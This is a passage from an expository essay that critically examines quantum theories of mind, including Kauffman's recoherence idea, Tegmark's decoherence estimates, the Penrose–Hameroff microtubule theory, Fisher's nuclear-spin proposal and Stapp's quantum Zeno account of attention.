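Error correction can repair a stored state because the encoding prevents the environment from forming a record of the stored alternatives, so even a perfect repair does not erase such a record. The three-qubit code represents the alternatives as three qubits all pointing right or all pointing left. Each qubit is equally likely to be "up" or "down" in both cases, so an environment that responds to whether one of them is up or down gains no information about the stored state.

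### States that do not decohere

A system can also avoid the damage altogether. Suppose that every environment spin responds equally strongly to two system spins. If one of these is "up" and the other "down", their effects on the environment cancel. They cancel just as well if the two are the other way round, so the environment ends in the same state in both cases and the following superposition keeps its coherence:

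$$a\,|\text{up, down}\rangle + b\,|\text{down, up}\rangle$$

Physicists call a set of states protected in this way a decoherence-free subspace. *Preserving coherence in quantum computation by pairing quantum bits* proposes an early scheme of this type, which pairs each qubit with an ancilla and stores the state in the pair.

The protection depends on how well the effects cancel. If the environment responds 1 percent less to one spin than to the other, coherence lasts about a hundred times longer than it would for a single spin, but it still disappears. In a cell, a slow change in an electric field might affect two neighbouring sites almost equally, but a water molecule can hit one without touching the other.

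Such states have a more basic drawback for a theory of agency. They keep their coherence because their surroundings respond to each alternative in the same way. If the woman at the meeting held her choice between "arm up" and "arm down" in a decoherence-free subspace, the choice could not affect her nerves until it left that subspace, and after that it would be exposed to decoherence like any other state.

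### Making new coherence in a noisy molecule

The papers by Briegel that Kauffman cites concern entanglement in warm, noisy molecules. *Dynamic entanglement in oscillating molecules and potential biological implications* (Cai, Popescu and Briegel, 2008) models a molecule that carries two spins and moves them together and apart as it changes shape. The environment is so hot that no entanglement could survive if the molecule stopped in any position.

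When the spins are far apart, contact with the environment brings them mostly into their lowest energy state, in which they are not entangled. As the molecule brings them together, their interaction grows stronger and the lowest energy state gradually becomes an entangled one. If this happens faster than the environment can disturb the spins, they become entangled. Noise from the environment then destroys the entanglement, the spins move apart, and the same noise returns them to their starting state, so the cycle can repeat.

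The energies in the model are plausible for biology. The gap between the energy levels must be at least comparable to thermal energy, about 0.025 electronvolts at room temperature, and hydrogen bonds and similar features of biological molecules have energies of 0.01 to 0.5 electronvolts. Guerreschi, Cai and colleagues (2011), in *Persistent dynamic entanglement from classical motion*, found the same effect with other kinds of noise. In very intense noise, the entanglement lasts only while something keeps the molecule moving.

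This counters the view that entanglement cannot exist in anything warm and wet. But each cycle begins by destroying whatever state the spins were in, including the amplitudes *a* and *b* of any superposition, and then produces the same standard state as the last. Kauffman's description of the papers as showing a "reversible passage" between quantum and classical states is therefore misleading.

Briegel and Popescu (2008), in *Entanglement and intra-molecular cooling in biological systems?*, distinguish stabilising one particular entangled state, which is their aim, from full error correction, which must protect any superposition. They call the first task "trivial" as a computation compared with the second. They say they have no experimental evidence for persistent entanglement of this kind in living things, and entanglement on the scale of whole brain states seems to them "virtually impossible".

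In 2014 Kauffman added that measurement can restore coherence. A sideways measurement on a fully decohered electron does leave it in "right" or "left", both of which are superpositions of "up" and "down". But an electron that started as "right" comes out "left" half the time, so the measurement gives it coherence without recovering its earlier state.

### A movement leaves records

Suppose a quantum system in the woman's brain is in the superposition *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩, where |0⟩ leads to "arm up" and |1⟩ to "arm down". For her choice to matter, the difference between the two states must spread, leaving records of the alternative. Ions cross the membranes of her nerve cells in one case and not in the other, her muscles use up fuel molecules and give off heat, and light bounces off a raised arm or a lowered one.

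Zurek (2018), in *Quantum Reversibility is Relative, Or Do Quantum Measurements Reset Initial Conditions?*, examines what such records do to reversal. His thought experiment has a system, an apparatus that measures it and a memory that copies the result. In the woman's case these could be the quantum system, a nerve signal and the position of her arm. After the copying, the joint state is

$$a\,|0\rangle|A_0\rangle|M_0\rangle + b\,|1\rangle|A_1\rangle|M_1\rangle$$

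Zurek then supposes that someone can reverse the measurement perfectly, as if by turning every velocity around. This returns the apparatus to its starting state, |*A*⟩, but does not touch the memory:

$$|A\rangle\left(a\,|0\rangle|M_0\rangle + b\,|1\rangle|M_1\rangle\right)$$

The system is still entangled with the memory. The off-diagonal entries of its density matrix contain the overlap ⟨*M*₁|*M*₀⟩, which is 0 if the record is reliable. In classical physics, the record would make no difference. Someone could read a coin as heads, write this down and return the measuring device to its starting position, and the coin and device would be as they were before. In quantum mechanics, the original superposition returns only if no record of the outcome survives anywhere.

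A single remaining record is enough to keep *r* at 0. This would happen if a reversal returned every ion, molecule and photon to its place except for one ion that ended up outside a nerve cell in one case and inside it in the other.

In Kauffman's theory, the mind moves the body by decohering and then recovers the coherence it lost, but the movement can have no lasting effect if that same coherence returns. The coherence that preceded the woman's movement does not return while the records of the movement remain. If something erases them all, it can return, but then her arm, her muscles and everyone's memory of the vote are as they would have been if she had not moved.

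Zurek allows one way around the rule. A friend of the observer could confirm that the observer has a record without learning what it contains, much as an error-correcting check shows that two qubits agree without showing which way they point. The friend could then, in principle, undo the whole measurement. But this would also erase the observer's record, so the workaround does not help. To undo the woman's vote, a friend would have to erase the woman's memory of how she voted.

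A copy also does not prevent reversal if the system was never in a superposition of the recorded alternatives. If the woman's brain was already definitely in the "arm up" state, there was no coherence between the alternatives to lose, but then decoherence played no part in her choice.

The argument so far assumes that the whole process is unitary. If measurement involves a real collapse, as Kauffman assumed in 2014, erasing the records would not bring back the superposition. Once the state has collapsed to "arm up", the other component no longer exists, so erasure would leave the system in |0⟩.

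### Partial recoherence and new coherence

A defender of Kauffman could reply that only part of the brain has to recohere. A molecule's properties can decohere separately, so an electron's position might leave a record while its spin stays coherent. Reversal can then succeed for the unrecorded property. But that property made no difference to the woman's arm, since any difference would have left a record of it.

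An imperfect record allows a compromise. Suppose that the two alternatives are equally likely, and that the best possible measurement on whatever records remain would identify the right one with probability *P*. The largest share of the coherence that a reversal could restore is then

$$r = 2\sqrt{P(1-P)}$$

If *P* is 0.9, up to 60 percent of the coherence could return, and if *P* is 0.99, only about 20 percent could. A quantum event that slightly changed a nerve cell's chance of firing might leave a record this weak. A raised arm leaves a far more reliable record, because everyone at the meeting can tell it from a lowered arm, so practically none of the coherence could be restored.

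Another reply is to give up reversal and rely on new coherence. After each movement, a process like the one in Briegel's models could prepare a fresh superposition, which would then decohere. The records of earlier movements could remain, so this version avoids the dilemma and is Kauffman's best option. It needs a steady supply of energy, which living cells have.

It also changes the theory. Because the old superposition is gone, anything that lasts from one decision to the next, such as the woman's memory of the debate or her reasons for supporting the motion, must be stored elsewhere, presumably in the ordinary structure and activity of her nerve cells. Those reasons could influence her vote only by affecting how the next superposition forms. In the model of Cai and colleagues, the molecule's shape and motion and the noise around it determine the new state, and the same cycle produces the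 same state every time. Kauffman would therefore still have to explain how her support for the motion changes the amplitudes *a* and *b*, and why that support needs a quantum system to move her arm.

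## How long coherence could last in the brain

Even if the brain keeps making new superpositions, they matter only if they last long enough for their alternatives to change and recombine. Whether they do depends on how the decoherence time compares with the time the brain process takes. A nerve cell fires in about a thousandth of a second, and speech, thought and movement take from a hundredth of a second to a second. Stapp argues that his theory doesn't need coherence to last that long, but most other quantum theories of mind do.

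### A nerve cell that fires and does not fire

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, made the best-known estimate. He starts with a nerve cell in a superposition of firing and resting. At rest, the inside of the cell's long fibre, the axon, is 0.07 volts below the outside. When the cell fires, sodium ions rush in until the inside is about 0.03 volts above it. The number of ions that cross is

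$$N = \frac{\pi d L f\,\varepsilon_0\,\Delta U}{q h}$$

The axon's diameter *d* is a hundredth of a millimetre, its length *L* is 10 centimetres, and the uninsulated fraction *f* of its surface is one thousandth. The voltage change Δ*U* is 0.1 volts, *q* is the charge of one ion, ε₀ is the electric constant, and the membrane's thickness *h* is 8 nanometres. These values give about two million ions, which Tegmark rounds to a million. In the superposition, each ion is both inside and outside the cell, in positions roughly 10 nanometres apart.

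Other ions and water molecules collide with these ions. At body temperature the colliding particles have a wavelength of about 0.03 nanometres, so a single collision is enough to distinguish the two positions. The coherence of one ion therefore falls as

$$r = e^{-\Gamma t} \qquad \Gamma = n\sigma v$$

where *n* is the number of surrounding particles per unit volume, σ is the target area that the ion presents to them and *v* is their speed. One ion on its own would stay coherent for about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. A collision with any of the million ions reveals whether the cell has fired, so Tegmark divides by a million and gets 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Ions that never collide still feel a different electrical pull in the two cases, and for this effect alone he gets 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

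These figures are too short to take literally, because a collision lasts far longer than 10⁻²⁰ seconds. In Tegmark's formula for the electrical pull, coherence falls as $e^{-t^2/2\tau^2}$, so it falls slowly at first. If each of the million ions disturbs a different neighbour, the exponents add and the time shrinks by a factor of 1,000 (the square root of a million) rather than a million, which gives about 10⁻¹⁶ seconds instead of 10⁻¹⁹. Tegmark also used 2 ions for every 10,000 water molecules, although his figures for sodium and potassium imply about 27. This slip makes the estimated time too long.

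Neither correction changes his conclusion, since 10⁻¹⁶ seconds is still ten trillion times shorter than a nerve impulse. Even his critics accept this part of the argument. If a superposition in the brain of the woman at the meeting leads to "arm up" or "arm down", it has decohered by the time it determines whether her nerve cells fire. Any lasting coherence would have to occur earlier, in something much smaller than a firing cell.

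### The microtubule theory

Microtubules are hollow tubes, about 25 nanometres across, that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. Their walls consist of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. In the 1990s the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that consciousness depends on quantum processes in these tubes.

Penrose holds that gravity makes superpositions collapse. If a mass is in a superposition of two arrangements, one of them becomes actual after a time of about

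$$t = \frac{\hbar}{E_G}$$

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and *E*_G is a gravitational energy that measures how much the two arrangements differ. The collapse happens sooner when more mass is displaced. Hameroff and Penrose (2014) propose that such collapses end the quantum processes in microtubules. According to *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will*, each collapse is a conscious moment and leaves the tubulins in definite states, which either trigger nerve impulses or don't.

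Unlike decoherence, this process has a single outcome. But the tubulins must stay coherent for a long time before gravity acts. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, report that the theory originally set this time at 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second. For gravity to act in that time, about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins must be in a joint superposition.

Tegmark tested the idea on a kink, a moving boundary between two stretches of a microtubule whose tubulins are electrically polarised in opposite directions. Calcium ions give the kink a charge of about a thousand electrons. Tegmark supposed that it was in two places at once, separated by at least the width of the tube. He ignored collisions with water, because defenders of the theory had argued that the water near a microtubule is ordered and belongs to the quantum system. He counted only the pull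 on a single nearby ion, which destroys coherence in a time of about

$$\tau \approx \frac{4\pi\varepsilon_0\,a^3\sqrt{mkT}}{N q^2 s}$$

The ion has mass *m* and is a distance *a* away, *N* is now the number of charges in the kink, *s* is the separation between the kink's two positions, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. With *a* and *s* both about 24 nanometres, the coherence time is roughly 10⁻¹³ seconds. A kink takes about 5 × 10⁻⁷ seconds to cross a short microtubule, so it would lose coherence before moving the width of an atom. Tegmark suspects that those who expected longer times had confused decoherence with friction, which acts far more slowly.

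### The reply, and its femtometre

In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński answered that Tegmark had modelled the wrong superposition. Their theory puts each tubulin in a superposition of two shapes, and the position of each atomic nucleus differs by only about a femtometre (10⁻¹⁵ metres) between the two shapes, roughly the size of a nucleus. No version of the theory includes Tegmark's superposition of a kink in two places.

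They also replaced the kink's charge with tubulin's dipole moment *p*, which measures how unevenly the protein's charge is distributed, and allowed for the way the surrounding medium weakens electrical forces by a factor ε, which they took to be 10:

$$\tau \approx \frac{4\pi\varepsilon_0\varepsilon\,a^4\sqrt{mkT}}{3\,q\,p\,s}$$

They calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, eight or nine powers of ten longer than Tegmark's. About seven of those come from the smaller separation. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, put a separation of Tegmark's size back into the dipole formula and got about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. (Their summary table gives 10⁻¹⁶, but the inputs they list give about 4 × 10⁻¹¹.)

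Hagan and his colleagues were right that Tegmark's kink was not their model. But the two shapes of tubulin differ by only a femtometre, and quantum motion already spreads each atom in a protein over a distance thousands of times larger. By a rough estimate, the two shapes of a single tubulin overlap by more than 99.9 percent, so they are almost the same state. This is why a superposition of them decoheres slowly, and also why a nerve cell could hardly respond differently to one than to the other. For the difference to raise the woman's arm, it would have to grow to the 10 nanometres that separate an ion inside a cell from one outside it, and Tegmark's short times would then apply.

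The reply's figure is also for one tubulin, but the theory needs billions in a joint superposition. If each tubulin disturbs its own neighbouring ions, the decoherence time is again divided by the square root of the number of tubulins. The table applies this to the longest times Hagan and colleagues give, with and without an extra layer of shielding they propose. Its second row uses a 2014 version of the theory, which shortened the wait by involving more tubulins.

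| Tubulins in superposition | Time gravity needs | Coherence without extra shielding | Coherence with extra shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹⁰ | 25 milliseconds | 0.7 nanoseconds | 0.7 microseconds |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 nanoseconds | 3 picoseconds | 3 nanoseconds |

Coherence ends too soon in every case. In the most favourable case it falls short by a factor of only about 30, but that case depends entirely on shielding. Hagan and his colleagues suggest that a gel of the protein actin surrounds bundles of microtubules and orders the water between them, so that nothing within hundreds of nanometres disturbs the tubulins. This would extend the decoherence time of a single tubulin to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds. However, a sphere of ordinary cell fluid 140 nanometres in radius contains about a million ions. A gel does not remove them, and the microtubules and actin carry charges that attract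 more.

They argue that ions gathering around a charged protein screen it, so its influence hardly reaches beyond a nanometre. This protects distant particles from disturbance, but the screening ions respond to the protein's state and so carry a record of it. Tegmark had left screening out because the nearest particles cause most of the decoherence.

They also suggest that the cell's energy supply keeps microtubules coherent, as pumping energy into a laser keeps its light coherent at room temperature. But laser light is coherent in that its waves stay in step, which does not require a superposition of distinguishable alternatives. In the Paris group's cavity, supplying more photons would have made the superposition decay faster.

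Rosa and Faber's most interesting objection is that Tegmark's formula makes the decoherence time proportional to the square root of the temperature, so it falls to zero at absolute zero, although experimenters cool quantum devices to preserve coherence. This happens because an ion records the protein's state as a small change in its momentum, and the same push is harder to detect in an ion that is already moving fast. Rosa and Faber show that the formula assumes the ion's position is spread over a much smaller distance than *a*. Near absolute zero this assumption fails, and a different formula applies, in which cooling lengthens the decoherence time. At body temperature the assumption holds easily, so the objection does not affect Tegmark's result for the brain.

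Tegmark meant one argument to apply to every such theory, which is that even a well-isolated part of the brain would decohere as soon as it communicated with nerve cells. This is true, but the isolated part could still be useful, because a quantum computer also stays isolated while it calculates and decoheres when someone reads the answer. Hagan and his colleagues describe a similar cycle, in which a gel surrounds the microtubules during the quantum stage and then turns liquid to let signals in and out. The force of Tegmark's objection therefore depends mainly on whether the isolated stage exists.

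### What exactly is in superposition?

To process quantum information, microtubules would need qubits, each with two definite states. In *The Revised Penrose-Hameroff Orchestrated Objective-Reduction Proposal for Human Consciousness* (2013), Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues complain that the theory no longer specifies any. In the theory's earlier form, the qubit was a tubulin switching between two shapes. In 2009 the same group found that this switch was an irreversible chemical reaction, which rules out the back-and-forth motion the theory needed.

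They had also tested the proposed source of long-lived coherence, Fröhlich condensation. The physicist Herbert Fröhlich had predicted that if a system of vibrating molecules received enough energy, the energy would collect in a single vibration. The group calculated that such a state would be "extremely incoherent". Significant effects at room temperature would also require parts of the system to be hotter than 500 kelvin (about 230 °C), which would destroy living tissue.

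Hameroff and Penrose then withdrew the switching qubit and listed other candidates, including electric dipoles from London forces, magnetic dipoles and nuclear spins. London forces arise when a brief fluctuation in one molecule's electron cloud induces a matching one in its neighbour. Reimers and his colleagues object that a fluctuation is not a state, so it cannot store a qubit. They also object that Hameroff and Penrose do not specify which nuclei's spins would be used. They add that processes that involve moving electrons usually lose coherence within 10 femtoseconds to 30 picoseconds. The longest of these times is nearly a billion times shorter than 25 milliseconds.

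The 2014 version requires coherence for only 10⁻⁷ seconds at a time. To connect these rapid collapses with experiences that last a large fraction of a second, it relies on beats, the slow rise and fall in strength when two oscillations have slightly different frequencies. But beats do not require quantum coherence, since they also occur between two guitar strings. At ten million collapses per second, 250,000 would occur in 25 milliseconds, and whatever connected them into one experience would have to last longer than each collapse.

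Supporters cite experiments by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group, which found electrical resonances in microtubules at frequencies from thousands to trillions of cycles per second. Ma and Wang call some of the group's results in living nerve cells important support for the idea that these oscillations influence firing, but want independent confirmation. Resonance alone is not evidence of a superposition. At body temperature, an oscillation of ten million cycles per second has about 650,000 quanta of thermal energy on average, and with that many it normally behaves classically, like a vibrating string.

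### Kauffman's argument from photosynthesis

Kauffman based his optimism about timescales on photosynthesis. In 2009 he cited an experiment on a light-harvesting protein in which coherence lasted more than 700 femtoseconds, the length of the longest trial. He called this "almost a nanosecond", inferred that coherence could last about a nanosecond at body temperature, and said that nerve cells are only a million times slower. He then argued that light takes about a millisecond to cross the brain, so a quantum process spread over the brain could probably reach the millisecond range.

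Both steps contain large errors. A nanosecond is a million femtoseconds, so 700 femtoseconds is less than a thousandth of a nanosecond and less than a billionth of a millisecond. Light crosses 15 centimetres in half a nanosecond and travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A signal in the fastest nerve fibres, which travels at up to 100 metres per second, does take about a millisecond to cross the brain.

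The argument would fail even with the right numbers. The time a signal takes to cross a system does not indicate how long the system stays coherent. Spreading a superposition across the brain would expose it to more molecules and normally make it decohere sooner.

The experiment was also done at 77 kelvin, or −196 °C. The experimenters excited the protein with short laser pulses and recorded an oscillating signal, which they took to be interference between electronic states spread over several pigment molecules. In 2017 Duan and colleagues made similar measurements in water at room temperature and found that electronic coherence lasted only about 60 femtoseconds. Cao and colleagues concluded in *Quantum biology revisited* (2020) that the longer oscillations came from molecular vibrations set off by the laser pulses, and that the electronic coherence was too brief to help transfer energy.

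Coherence does exist in warm proteins, and 60 femtoseconds is still 60 times longer than the one femtosecond that Kauffman considered normal. But the coherence would have to last more than ten billion times longer to match the duration of a nerve impulse.

### Light in microtubules

More recent evidence comes from tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it as fluorescence. One experiment found that the absorbed energy travels an average of 6.6 nanometres from tryptophan to tryptophan before it is lost, which is farther than the standard theory of random hopping easily explains. Ma and Wang therefore find it more natural to suppose that the energy moves coherently. They also cite excited states in microtubules that last about 10⁻⁸ seconds, and conclude that 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ seconds is a reasonable range for how long coherence lasts.

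That conclusion confuses how long an excitation lasts with how long its coherence lasts. A tryptophan molecule can stay excited for nanoseconds after its surroundings have destroyed the coherence between states in which different tryptophans are excited. In the density matrix, the diagonal entries describe the excitation and the off-diagonal entries describe the coherence. The energy also travels only a short distance, on average less than the 8-nanometre length of a tubulin unit.

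*Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026) reports that anaesthetics shortened the distance by 12 to 15 percent, to 5.6 nanometres with etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. The experimenters themselves attribute this to the drugs changing how the surrounding material weakens electrical forces between tryptophans. Such a change would slow random hopping as well as coherent transport.

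Babcock and colleagues reported in 2024 that large networks of tryptophans show superradiance, in which many molecules share one excitation and emit light faster than they would separately. They measured a higher fluorescence yield, the fraction of absorbed light that a sample re-emits, when tubulins were assembled into microtubules. From calculations, they attribute the increase to states shared by tens of thousands of tryptophans. This is a collective quantum effect in a biological structure at ordinary temperatures, but superradiance shortens the excited state. The experiment also did not follow a superposition over time or connect one with nerve activity. Most of the evidence for such optical effects comes from samples outside living animals. The March 2026 review *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* finds no empirical support for long-lived coherence in microtubules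 at body temperature.

### Drugs that stabilise microtubules

If anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disrupting microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay the effect. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this with eight rats in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. They measured how long each rat breathed the anaesthetic isoflurane before it could no longer turn itself over when placed on its back. After an injection of epothilone B, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose this ability. The researchers taking the measurements did not know which injections contained the drug.

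However, all the sessions with the drug came after the sessions without it, and rats can become tolerant to isoflurane. In four other rats that never received epothilone B, the time also increased by 69 seconds between the early and late sessions of a longer series. Khan and colleagues estimate that tolerance would add at most 40 seconds in the main experiment, based on an increase of 2.5 seconds per day over 16 days. But after a break, the time for the four untreated rats increased by 4.5 seconds per day. At that rate, tolerance would add 72 seconds over 16 days, which could account for the whole effect. A stronger test would give one group the drug and another a dummy injection on the same schedule.

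Other studies provide similar evidence. Ma and Wang describe an experiment with mice, published in 2025, that broadly reproduced the result with different drugs. In an earlier study, breast cancer patients who had received microtubule-stabilising chemotherapy needed more opioid painkillers during surgery, though not more anaesthetic.

Microtubules may well contribute to anaesthesia. They transport materials inside nerve cells and help change the connections between those cells, so a drug that affects microtubules could alter an animal's response to anaesthetics through these ordinary functions. None of these experiments measured coherence, and a positive result would support any theory in which microtubules matter to anaesthesia, whether classical or quantum.

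### Nuclear spins

The nucleus of a phosphorus atom in the brain is much better isolated than an electron or a protein. Its spin has only two states and responds to magnetic fields but not to electric ones, so the constant electrical disturbance from water and ions hardly affects it. In 2015 the physicist Matthew Fisher proposed that a Posner molecule, a cluster of calcium and phosphate with the formula Ca₉(PO₄)₆, could protect six such nuclei and keep them coherent for seconds, minutes or longer.

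Fisher also suggested how the spins could influence nerve cells. Chemical reactions would produce entangled phosphates, which would end up in different Posner molecules and enter different cells. Whether two Posner molecules bind together would depend on their spins. Binding would make them release calcium, which triggers the release of neurotransmitters, so entangled spins could make distant cells fire together. The proposal therefore addresses both how a quantum state could stay well isolated and how it could affect a nerve cell.

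The coherence time remains uncertain. Player and Hore calculated in 2018 that magnetic interactions between the nuclei limit entanglement to 37 minutes under idealised conditions, and argued that the real time was probably much shorter. Ma and Wang conclude from this work that entanglement could not last even seconds, but the 37-minute limit alone does not show that. Later calculations suggest that the clusters are less symmetrical than Fisher assumed, which would weaken their protection against decoherence, or that other calcium phosphate clusters form instead. As of April 2026, nobody had directly observed entangled nuclear spins in a Posner molecule, either in a test tube or in an animal.

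Researchers can test Fisher's theory by comparing isotopes of an element, which have almost the same chemistry but can differ in nuclear spin. In a 2020 experiment with anaesthetised mice, removing calcium from the fluid around the brain deepened the anaesthesia, and adding it reversed the effect. Calcium-43, which has nuclear spin, worked as well as calcium-40, which has none. This is some evidence against the theory, because a magnetic calcium nucleus should disturb the phosphorus spins next to it. Two lithium isotopes did affect animals' behaviour differently, but ordinary chemical differences might explain that.

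*Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice* compared four isotopes of xenon, a gas that acts as an anaesthetic although it hardly reacts with anything. The table gives the concentration at which half of the mice could no longer turn themselves over, so a higher figure means a weaker anaesthetic.

| Isotope | Nuclear spin | With 0.5% isoflurane | Xenon alone (calculated) |
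|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 15% | 70% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 16% | 72% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 22% | 99% |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 23% | 105% |

The isotopes with spin were about 30 percent less potent. Mass is unlikely to be the cause, because xenon-131 and xenon-132 differ in mass by less than 1 percent. The values for xenon alone are calculations, and the last cannot be reached at normal pressure. *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (2024), which is sympathetic to quantum theories, still says the difference in potency needs confirmation.

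If the result holds up, radical pairs might explain it instead of Posner molecules. These pairs form when a reaction briefly leaves two molecules with one unpaired electron each. The two electrons' spins start in an entangled state, which nearby nuclear spins change, and the reaction's products depend on the spin state. Radical pairs typically last about a microsecond, and many researchers think birds use them to sense the Earth's magnetic field.

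Kerskens and López-Pérez claimed in 2022 to have found more direct evidence of entanglement in the human brain. They used a magnetic resonance scan designed to suppress ordinary signals and recorded small bursts of signal in step with the heartbeat, which they attributed to entangled proton spins. A critic replied that each heartbeat moves blood and brain tissue, which could produce such bursts without entanglement. By April 2026 no independent group had published a replication.

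A radical pair is the closest thing in this evidence to what Kauffman needs. It is a superposition in warm tissue whose loss of coherence can change the yield of a reaction, and that reaction could affect how easily a nerve cell fires. But nothing in the mechanism makes the yield depend on what the animal is thinking or feeling. The xenon experiment found a difference in dose between groups of mice but did not measure a superposition in their brains.

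## Stapp's proposal: attention as repeated measurement

In *Decoherence, Quantum Zeno Effect, and the Efficacy of Mental Effort* (2000), Henry Stapp accepts Tegmark's decoherence times, which imply that coherence in the brain disappears almost at once. He argues that they do not undermine a theory in which the mind acts by repeatedly measuring the brain. His reply to Tegmark later that year gives decoherence a "constructive" role, in which it turns the brain's state into a mixture of nearly classical alternatives that the mind then acts on.

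### Questions from the mind, answers from nature

The alternatives arise at synapses. When a signal reaches the end of a nerve fibre, calcium ions enter through channels about a nanometre wide. To release a packet of neurotransmitter, they must reach a trigger site about 50 nanometres away. Passing through such a narrow channel makes an ion's velocity uncertain, and Stapp calculates that its position on arrival is uncertain by about the width of the ion. The packet is then in a superposition of released and not released.

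This estimate assumes the ion flies straight to its target, which would take less than a nanosecond. *Quantum Leaps in Philosophy of Mind* (Bourget, 2004) cites a study in which the journey takes about 200 microseconds, so the ion collides with water molecules all the way. The collisions destroy coherence but magnify the uncertainty, as they do for billiard balls. Stapp's conclusion therefore still holds. The brain's state spreads into a mixture of a huge number of alternatives, and decoherence does not select one of them.

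Stapp follows von Neumann and Wigner in supposing that a collapse linked to conscious experience selects the outcome. First the mind poses a yes-or-no question about the brain, then "nature" answers it at random, with probabilities given by the Born rule. In *Physicalism Versus Quantum Mechanics*, Stapp compares the process to the game of twenty questions. For the woman at the meeting, the question might be whether her brain contains the pattern of activity that raises her arm. *Philosophy of Mind and the Problem of Free Will* (Stapp 2008) calls such a pattern a template for action, meaning that it tends to produce the action if it lasts long enough.

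In the mathematics, a question is a projector, *P*. It keeps the part of the state for which the answer is "yes" and removes the rest, while 1 − *P* does the opposite. Posing the question changes the density matrix as follows:

$$\rho \;\longrightarrow\; P\rho P + (1-P)\,\rho\,(1-P)$$

The entries within the "yes" and "no" parts stay the same, and the off-diagonal entries linking the two parts become zero. For a system with only two states, this turns the equal superposition into the coin-toss mixture. Nature's answer then leaves only one of the two parts. The chance of "yes" is the sum of the diagonal entries in the "yes" part.

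The mind has little power in this scheme, because it cannot choose the answer. In the 2000 versions, it does not choose the question either. The state of the brain determines which possible experience is most probable, and the mind can only consent to asking about that one. Stapp also postulates that mental effort makes the questions come faster, and any effect the mind has on the brain depends on what this faster rate can achieve.

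### How frequent questions hold a system in place

The quantum Zeno effect is the slowing of a quantum system's change by frequent measurement. Physicists named it after the Greek philosopher Zeno, who argued that a flying arrow cannot move. Suppose that nature has just answered "yes", so that the system is in a state |ψ⟩ inside the "yes" part. After a short time *d*, the Schrödinger equation gives

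$$|\psi(d)\rangle \approx |\psi\rangle - \frac{i\,d}{\hbar}\,H|\psi\rangle$$

where *H* is the Hamiltonian. The part of this state that has leaked out of "yes" has an amplitude proportional to *d*. By the Born rule, the chance that the next answer is "no" is therefore proportional to *d*²:

$$p_{\text{leak}} \approx (Vd)^2 \qquad V = \frac{1}{\hbar}\,\big\lVert (1-P)H|\psi\rangle \big\rVert$$

A period *T* contains *T*/*d* questions, so the chance of a "no" at some point in the period is about

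$$\frac{T}{d}\,(Vd)^2 = V^2\,T\,d$$

Halving the interval between questions halves this chance, and in the limit of continuous questioning the system never leaves. It can still change within the "yes" part, undisturbed by the questions, so *PHP* in effect replaces *H*. A leaking tyre behaves differently because the air it loses between checks is proportional to *d*, not *d*², so the total loss over an hour is the same however often someone checks the pressure.

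The two-state system turns steadily from |0⟩ into |1⟩. If an experimenter measures it *n* times at equal intervals during this change, the chance of finding it in |0⟩ every time is cos²ⁿ(90°/*n*). This is 0 for one measurement, 25 percent for two, 78 percent for ten and 97.6 percent for a hundred. Wayne Itano and his colleagues demonstrated the effect with trapped ions in 1990.

The mind can also move a system by asking about a slightly different state each time. De Barros (2014), in *On a Model of Quantum Mechanics and the Mind*, describes a version of Stapp's theory in which the mind strengthens an oscillating field this way. Each time the mind asks whether the amplitude is larger by a small step Δ, the answer is "yes" with a probability of about 1 − Δ². A thousand steps of 0.01 would raise the amplitude by 10 about 90 percent of the time, whereas a single question about the final amplitude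 would practically never get a "yes".

### William James on effort

Stapp finds the same view of the will in the work of the psychologist William James. James thought that the brain determines which ideas can catch a person's attention, but that effort may determine how long an idea stays. An extra second of attention can decide which of two evenly matched ideas leads to action. He wrote that the function of effort is to keep affirming a thought "which, if left to itself, would slip away". In Stapp's theory, the woman at the meeting raises her arm by attending to the idea of raising it. Her effort speeds up the questions, which holds the template in place until her muscles respond.

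Stapp reports that his theory was already in place when a colleague showed him these passages. He argues that it also fits later experiments on attention, in which people process many perceptions in parallel but select actions one at a time. The resemblance is weak evidence for quantum measurement, because a classical circuit in which an active pattern of nerve cells reinforces itself would also keep a thought from slipping away. Stapp does not claim that classical models must fail. James himself made his account conditional on the feeling of effort not being deceptive.

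### Why a mixture is not an obstacle

The derivation of the Zeno effect works whether the brain is coherent or decohered. If the brain's state is a mixture of many alternatives, the leakage from each grows with *d*², so the average does too. Bourget, who rejects Stapp's theory on other grounds, defends it on this point. The mixture is improper, meaning that all the alternatives are still present, so measurements can still act on it.

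This settles what state the brain may be in when the questions begin. But Stapp also writes that the effect does not originate in interference, which goes too far. In an isolated system, probability can flow from "yes" to "no" only through the off-diagonal entries that link them. These entries are zero just after a question and then grow in proportion to *d*. The flow is proportional to them, so the total leakage grows with *d*². Each new question resets the entries to zero before much has leaked.

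The Zeno effect therefore depends on what happens to coherence between one question and the next. The environment also affects coherence during that time, so it matters how fast the environment acts and whether it distinguishes the same alternatives as the mind's question.

### An electron in three wells

*Monte Carlo Simulation of Quantum Zeno Effect in the Brain* (Georgiev, 2014) tested the theory on a model of an ion channel, a protein that lets ions through a nerve cell's membrane. Part of the channel senses the voltage across the membrane. Georgiev assumes that an electron's position in this sensor controls whether the channel opens. When a cell is close to its firing threshold, a single channel can determine whether it fires. He estimates that thousands of cells in the human cortex are this close to their threshold every second.

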